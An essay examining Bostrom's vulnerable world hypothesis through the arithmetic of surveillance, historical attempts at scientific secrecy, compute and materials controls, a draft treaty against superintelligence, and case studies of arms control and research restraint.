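Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent and cannot uninvent it afterwards.

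His main thought experiment, "easy nukes", changes one fact about physics. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose Szilard had instead discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If he got President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway.

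If people could build nuclear weapons from common materials such as glass and batteries, governments might respond, after losing a few cities, by confiscating those materials, searching homes and executing people on the spot for having them. In a more pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

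The vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features:

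1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
2. **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

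Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear forces that an enemy could wipe out by striking first | Global governance |
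| 2b | Vast numbers of people gain from acts that each do a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and responsible people use it anyway | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that others hold back too |

Only type 1 clearly requires governments to watch everybody. Bostrom's real-world candidate for type 2a is a race to build superintelligent AI, in which a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose to someone more reckless. As long as only a few companies can compete, governments could stop that race without watching everybody.

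### Is the world vulnerable?

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more doubtful. People often claim that technologies such as guns, germs and hacking are letting smaller groups do more damage, but Hanson has not seen a data series that shows this for any of them. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons using an index of lethality. Rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

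That is decent evidence that mass destruction won't gradually become easy, but only weak evidence that a sudden discovery won't make it so. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff, who had long experience with weapons, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's knowledge of ordinary explosives didn't help him, because the bomb worked on a different principle.

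Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the fissile material, not the energy. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nobody knew that fissile material would be so hard to make until physicists had studied the problem. Nielsen proposes an opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities would make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under the present world order. He sees a range of positions between the two. We have no good way to put a probability on either, because that would require evidence about inventions nobody has made.

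### Why Bostrom rejects the milder remedies

Governments could avoid black balls by stopping technological development altogether. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Giving up particular lines of research is more sensible, provided somebody can identify the dangerous ones in time.

Changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between the reduced number of willing attackers and the original number. The chance of this is about 10 per cent if the number needed is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from one to a thousand, and about 5 per cent if the range extends to a million. Better screening could still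 be useful early on, when only the staff of certain laboratories can use a dangerous technique.

Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. Secrecy and control of materials can work for some technologies, but Bostrom thinks they can't work for every possible one. That leaves preventive policing and global governance. The policing would need surveillance and interception good enough to stop almost any forbidden act before it happens, and the governance would have to be strong enough to make every state take part.

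He also doubts that governments could wait until they saw the danger. A scientific article published last week might let a blogger explain today how to kill millions of people, but a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, though he accepts that this would increase the risk of oppression.

Bostrom claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, so this should not be read as a plan. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the downsides, such as a world government that nobody could remove, because he thinks they are already well known. He does not say whether stronger policing and governance would be good overall.

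### The arithmetic of watching everyone

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

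That is still roughly true. For 8.3 billion people, the cost would be about $1.16 trillion a year. This is slightly under 1 per cent of a world economy now worth a little over $120 trillion, and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. But in a country with an average income of $1,000, it would take 14 per cent of national income, so rich countries would have to pay for poor ones. The $140 per person is also an assumption rather than an estimate, and it allows only 1.6 cents to record, transmit and analyse each hour of a person's life.

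Reliability is a much harder problem than cost. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is about 8,300 people worldwide. If a technology let each of them make one attempt to kill billions, the police would have to stop more than 99.988 per cent of the attempts to keep the expected number of successes below one. At that rate, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one attempt succeeded. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require stopping about 99.9987 per cent.

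These figures depend on how much damage one attack does. If each attacker could destroy only one city, and civilisation could survive the loss of 100 cities, stopping 98.8 per cent of attacks would be enough on average, though no police force comes close to that rate against ordinary murder.

A system with several stages also misses some plotters at each stage. If the software flagged 99.9 per cent of real plots, and officers recognised and stopped 99.9 per cent of the flagged plots, about 17 attacks would succeed.

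False alarms would be common even with excellent software. If it raised one per person per decade, a very low rate for software that judges everything people do, officers would have about 2.3 million cases to review every day. Staffing would be manageable, since fewer than 50,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them at ten minutes each. But if all 8,300 plotters acted within the same decade, only about one alarm in a million would be real. An officer who reviewed 48 alarms a day, with no days off, would meet a real plotter about once every 57 years and would find it hard to stay alert.

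Premise 4 is therefore right about the hardest type 1 cases. Stopping them by policing alone would require near-total control, and no government has come close to the necessary reliability. But the calculation assumes that everyone knows the dangerous idea and can get whatever they need to use it, so it matters whether secrecy or control of materials could prevent that.

### Secrecy in physics

Szilard tried to keep an idea secret. In early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States and France not to publish evidence that splitting uranium released the spare neutrons his chain reaction needed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and that April it published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive.

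Szilard had more success in 1940, when Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used to build a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme, but the secret may well have been worth keeping. Later that year, American journals began to hold back papers on fission through a voluntary committee of scientists.

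A group of scientists can give away a secret by suddenly going quiet. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and found that leading physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. The letter was not decisive, because Stalin already had reports from spies in Britain.

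Law has not worked much better than voluntary restraint. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. As Bostrom notes, inventors can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. The rules on nuclear weapons are stricter. Information about their design is classified as soon as somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

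The government tested those rules in 1979, when The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, and he believed that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article. A builder would first need a fission bomb, which requires uranium or plutonium.

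A secret can get out even if most of the people who know it are responsible. Suppose each group that knows it has an independent one-in-ten chance of publishing. With five groups, the chance that at least one will publish is 41 per cent, and with fifty it is over 99 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, because the decision falls to whoever is most in favour of publishing.

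### Codebreaking in the 1970s and in 2026

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, found that academics had started doing original work in its field. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could break arms-export law. Researchers presented their papers anyway. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then withdrew it after he protested. The NSA eventually settled for asking academics to submit papers for voluntary review.

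In 2026 the NSA had far fewer people to persuade. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government their AI models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

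The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the request came some weeks earlier, before rumours of a breakthrough spread online. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had already told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

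VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company paused. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed the reports of a request. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they did not announce a pause. They argued that researchers need to look for weaknesses early so defenders have time to act.

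They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people should trust a cipher only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and both AI companies have an interest in continuing their research. Still, the argument is persuasive for cryptography because replacements exist for vulnerable ciphers. It would be much weaker for a method of making a deadly virus with no available vaccine, because defenders who learnt of the method could do little with it.

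The government also faced the problem that Szilard has in Bostrom's story. On 2 December it urged organisations to move quickly to the new standards, but it had to give some reason for the hurry, which revealed to rivals that there was something to find. People were already speculating that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish. On 28 November, Cook (2026) discussed this speculation in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later the companies confirmed that they had unpublished results. As with the physicists in 1942, outsiders could learn something from what the experts were not publishing, although this time some of them drew the wrong conclusion.

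### Independent discovery

Keeping an idea secret may not stop it, because somebody else can have the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that such "multiples" were the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions arose because a second researcher heard of the discovery and gave up.

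We cannot tell from these lists how often ideas recur, because historians notice famous coincidences and may count two different inventions as one. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model in 1963. If 1,000 people each choose one of 1,000 apples at random, about 37 per cent of the apples will be chosen by no one, 37 per cent by one person and 26 per cent by two or more. Price found that this model fitted Merton's counts fairly well.

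In this model, a discoverer who keeps quiet has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the idea from everybody. But if five times as many people are searching, that chance falls below 1 per cent. AI could have much the same effect as more searchers, making secrecy less likely to work in any field where AI can do the research.

Two cases from cryptography show how long secrecy can delay an idea. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, secretly invented the main methods of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974. That secret lasted about four years, until academics in the United States reinvented the methods in 1976 and 1977, some 20 years before GCHQ admitted to having them. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Nobody published it until about 1990, some 16 years later.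 Bostrom points out that fully successful suppression might leave no public trace, so the known cases probably make secrecy look less effective than it is.

Recent delays have been far shorter. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input ten days before OpenAI's release. If OpenAI had suppressed its proof, the result would still have come out at once unless Anthropic had agreed to keep it secret too. The two companies also found weaknesses in cryptography separately, which is further evidence that developers with similar models tend to find similar things.

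But these cases also show that only a few people might need to agree to stop an idea. For now, only a handful of companies have models that can make such discoveries, and the models need large numbers of chips. The NSA could not have stopped every mathematician in 1977, since they needed little more than pencil and paper, but in 2026 it could speak to nearly every American company with such a model, though not to a foreign developer that caught up.

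### Controlling what an idea needs

A government doesn't have to suppress an idea if using it requires something scarce. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no experience of weapons and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a credible design. So the design of a basic bomb has not been much of a secret for decades, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. The obstacle is getting the material. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that much takes a large plant or a long time.

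Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, who said a crude bomb able to knock down the World Trade Center would need about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Of these, only the plutonium is hard to get.

AI chips are also scarce. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips run in data centres that use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide. Governments can therefore restrict the chips without watching the whole population, although smugglers already get some past American export controls. Premise 4 is too strong for technologies like these, because a government can stop most attempts to develop them by controlling a few factories.

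Such controls weaken when people find an easier way to do the same thing. Gas centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older uranium enrichment plants used and fit in much smaller buildings, so a country can hide them more easily. Bostrom would discourage research on laser enrichment because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth making bombs easier to build.

If the cost of a project falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r) years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

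| Fall in cost each year | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.0 years |
| Threefold | 6.3 years |
| Fourfold | 5.0 years |
| Tenfold | 3.0 years |

If costs fell threefold each year, a project that only a government or a giant company can afford today would be within reach of a small business in a little over six years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, though the uncertainty range was wide, from about five to 14 months. Cheaper chips bring the total fall in cost to roughly fourfold a year. The rate in 2026 may well be higher, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February and more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of that.

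These figures apply to matching an existing system, while the cost of building the best one has generally risen. They would matter most if a particular level of AI were dangerous in anyone's hands. A compute limit could then protect people for a few years. But if the compute needed to reach that level fell to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would have to drop to 10²¹ after about 6.3 years to remain effective. One high-end chip from 2023 could do that many calculations in about a month.

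### A treaty that restricts research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a detailed attempt to address this problem. MIRI, an American organisation, believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. Under Article I, states would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means. They would also help with, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent states outside the treaty from developing it.

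The drafters compare their proposed treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to contain weapons that already exist. They want stronger obligations because they think it would be unacceptable for anyone, anywhere, to create superintelligence even once. Their treaty would also have to stop people from creating it by accident. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

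The draft has two main sets of limits. The limits on hardware would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the rules would cover many universities and fairly small companies.

The limits on research would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes research into better training algorithms, which let people do more with fewer chips and so undermine the hardware limits.

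Inspectors can count chips but cannot see a researcher's ideas, so the treaty would rely on national laws and on checks of the people and organisations able to do the forbidden work. Enforcement is more feasible because most ideas in AI need testing on many chips, and a researcher without a large computer might never learn whether a good idea works. But the tests may need fewer chips as algorithms improve, and a researcher could work on some of the theory with only a notebook.

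The draft therefore falls between ordinary arms control and the control that premise 4 describes. It would forbid a branch of computer science almost everywhere, but it would not put a camera on everyone. As with the American bill to ban superintelligence, whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous one expects superintelligence to be.

### Buying time for a defence

Delay is more valuable if people use it to prepare. Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order still matters. A vaccine that arrives a year before an engineered virus could save millions of people who would die if it came a year after the virus.

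The move to new encryption standards is a current example. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. Suppose others would take an average of four years to rediscover the weaknesses, with the same chance of success each month. The secret would have an 86 per cent chance of lasting the seven months to mid-2027, but only a 29 per cent chance of lasting five years. Secrecy could therefore protect organisations that move quickly, but slow ones would probably be exposed. Moving late also doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and can decode later.

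Bostrom admits, citing Collingridge, that the principle is hard to apply because people have to tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. He thinks some cases are clear enough to act on, such as avoiding work on biological weapons and supporting better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The principle also cannot solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or impossible.

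Nielsen adds that the market does not pay for enough protection, because a company that makes everyone slightly safer cannot charge everyone for it. He suggests exploring taxes on the harm that technologies cause, perhaps including an AI danger tax modelled on a carbon tax. Officials can measure a power station's emissions, but they would have to base part of an AI danger tax on harm that has not happened yet.

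## Has the world ever held back a technology?

Many people believe that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. If they are right, there is little point in designing better treaties, because somebody will build it anyway. There are enough historical cases to test this claim.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present. It counts an attempt as a success if it changed what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if some states cheated or the restraint later ended. By that standard some attempts have succeeded, but they are exceptions. Failures go back at least to 1139, when Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians (Kühn). Christian armies kept using them until they had good enough guns.

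### Bans agreed before wide use

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons drifted with the wind, so their bombs would have fallen on soldiers and civilians alike. Delegates kept the ban short because they expected steerable airships that could bomb accurately. The agreement had no inspectors, though an air raid is hard to hide. It expired on schedule, and at a second conference in 1907, when airships and the first aeroplanes were already flying, several great powers refused to renew it. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in November 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

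The delegates who banned aerial bombing in 1899 foresaw its harm four years before the Wright brothers flew. This counts against premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that nobody knows a technology's effects until people use it widely. But the ban still failed, because bombing turned out to be useful.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification has lasted much longer. Between 1967 and 1972 the United States had seeded clouds over South-East Asia to wash out enemy supply routes, and people feared that armies would one day cause droughts or earthquakes. The convention allows peaceful use and bans hostile use of any technique with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so a small hostile rain-making operation might still be legal. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. No state is confirmed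 to have broken the convention, but nobody has shown that a weather weapon would be worth having.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a better example, because the weapon existed. American forces were developing several designs, and a Chinese company was already advertising one for export. Doctors and the Red Cross warned that cheap lasers could blind soldiers in large numbers, and campaigners compared them to poison gas. The protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. It has no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth say it has worked "remarkably well to date". An army gives up little by complying, since it can stop an enemy soldier with an ordinary rifle.

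### Nuclear weapons before and after the Baruch Plan

Governments tried to agree on controls for nuclear weapons after everyone had seen what the technology could do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years after 1945 as a brief period when governments seriously discussed radical proposals. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented one to the United Nations. Under his plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could use a veto to block the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

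The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it was already working on its own. It also would not agree to strict monitoring and sanctions, according to *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022). The plan was effectively dead by the end of 1946, little more than a year after Hiroshima.

States settled for something less ambitious in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Kühn thinks the superpowers first had to come close to war, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but commits them to pursue disarmament. It forbids all other states to acquire nuclear weapons and, in return, offers them help with civil nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

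In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. By that count, roughly three-quarters were in states that have no nuclear weapons today, including South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

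The treaty was only one reason more states did not build nuclear weapons. American security guarantees reassured allies that might have wanted their own, and fissile material was difficult and expensive to make. Inspectors failed to uncover Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. Trager cites critics who argue that sharing civil nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Still, the treaty is the best evidence that global rules can restrain a transformative technology, since many of the states that went without nuclear weapons could have built them and some had started.

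Few other arms agreements have inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that only two major agreements outside the nuclear field have required verification since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up its germ weapons programme in 1969, after officials concluded that such weapons had little use on the battlefield. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Soviet leaders set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Its staff worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and some tried to make the diseases more dangerous through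 genetic engineering.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the plant. They learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

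*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the convention as an example of how weak arms control is without credible verification. Trager is more favourable, arguing that even a violated ban is valuable. Researchers could not openly admit to working on germ weapons, and when he wrote, only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to have them. He accepts that nobody can be certain what states would have built without the convention.

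Both views seem right. The convention probably kept many states from starting programmes, because a ban makes recruitment, funding and boasting harder. But it did not stop a superpower that wanted the weapons, and one such programme would be enough to cause a catastrophe if its pathogen could kill billions.

### Restraint led by scientists

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but they worried that bacteria able to live in the human gut might escape carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses. The pause had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

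The pause on some genetic engineering experiments lasted about seven months. At a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The most dangerous of these needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The American government made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, though companies could choose whether to follow them. Officials began to relax the rules within a few years, as experiments suggested that the danger had been exaggerated. Insulin made by engineered bacteria reached patients in 1982.

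Asilomar is a good example of adaptive regulation and shows that society can pause a technology without losing its benefits. It is weaker evidence about permanent restraint, because the scientists wanted and expected to resume the work. They also left biological weapons off the agenda. While they were debating how to contain engineered bacteria, Soviet planners were working out how to use the same methods in weapons.

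Scientists tried to hold back heritable genome editing, which changes a person's genes in a way that their children can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad public agreement. Many countries already banned it, but others, including China, relied mainly on guidelines for clinics and researchers.

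In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. Hospital ethics reviews had not stopped him, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not make them public. Other researchers condemned the work almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made editing embryos for pregnancy a specific crime. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that banned such work, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it.

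One scientist broke the norm within three years, but nobody else announced a birth from an edited embryo in the seven years after that. Scientists and governments responded by strengthening the restraint, which they could do because the harm was limited to a few children. The norm is still under pressure. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing could be made safe.

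Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules in these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that the bacteria's natural predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror life, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs.

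Some of the 38 scientists who made the appeal had been working towards a mirror cell, and they gave up research they cared about. Their decision is encouraging, and they described specifically how mirror bacteria could cause harm, which is what a regulator needs to ban something in advance. But they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody could have made one by now even without the appeal. The appeal won't be properly tested until a competent laboratory could make one with a year or two of work.

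### Autonomous weapons

States have been negotiating for more than ten years over weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. Trager recalls that at the end of 2021, after eight years of discussion, governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

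In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

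Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, it proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

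The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. By November 2026 armies were using these weapons in conflicts including those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, so the advantage of starting talks early is mostly gone.

Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with landmines. The 1997 landmine treaty came from a separate process without a consensus rule. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they decided they might need mines.

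### How researchers choose their cases

A few well-known examples cannot show how often restraint works, so several researchers have tried to collect more. *Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, from the American research organisation CNA, examines six arms agreements. Scharre and Lamberth cover a much longer list of attempts at arms control, including failures. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller. He says many of these cases need much more investigation.

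The research group AI Impacts looks for what it calls resisted temptations, cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* explains that researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then pick a promising one to study. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that have been investigated and a longer set that are only plausible.

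The world has held back geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and would cost a thousandth of that amount. Yet opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments. Regulators held back nuclear power and the vaccine trials partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good.

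We can't calculate the rate of success from these collections. Researchers who search for restraint will find it, and nobody has a list of every technology that might have been restrained. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties much better than machines that nobody built, and they may assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. We don't know which bias is larger, but the lists do show that restraint has happened many times.

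### What the successful cases have in common

The table compares the main cases on five conditions. Its entries are rough judgments of the situation when people tried to agree on a limit.

| Case | Value to users | Can outsiders see it? | Who could do it? | Substitutes | Earlier disaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Low, then high | Yes | A few powers | Artillery | None | Ban lapsed |
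| Environmental modification, 1977 | Unproven | Partly | A few powers | Ordinary bombs | None, but a scandal | Ban held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Mostly in use | Several states | Rifles, dazzling lasers | None | Ban held |
| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Very high | Tests and most large plants | Dozens of states, in time | A nuclear-armed ally | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Spread slowed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Disputed | Hardly | Many states | Nuclear weapons | None recent | Secretly broken |
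| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | Hardly | Many laboratories | Safer strains | None | Paused, then regulated |
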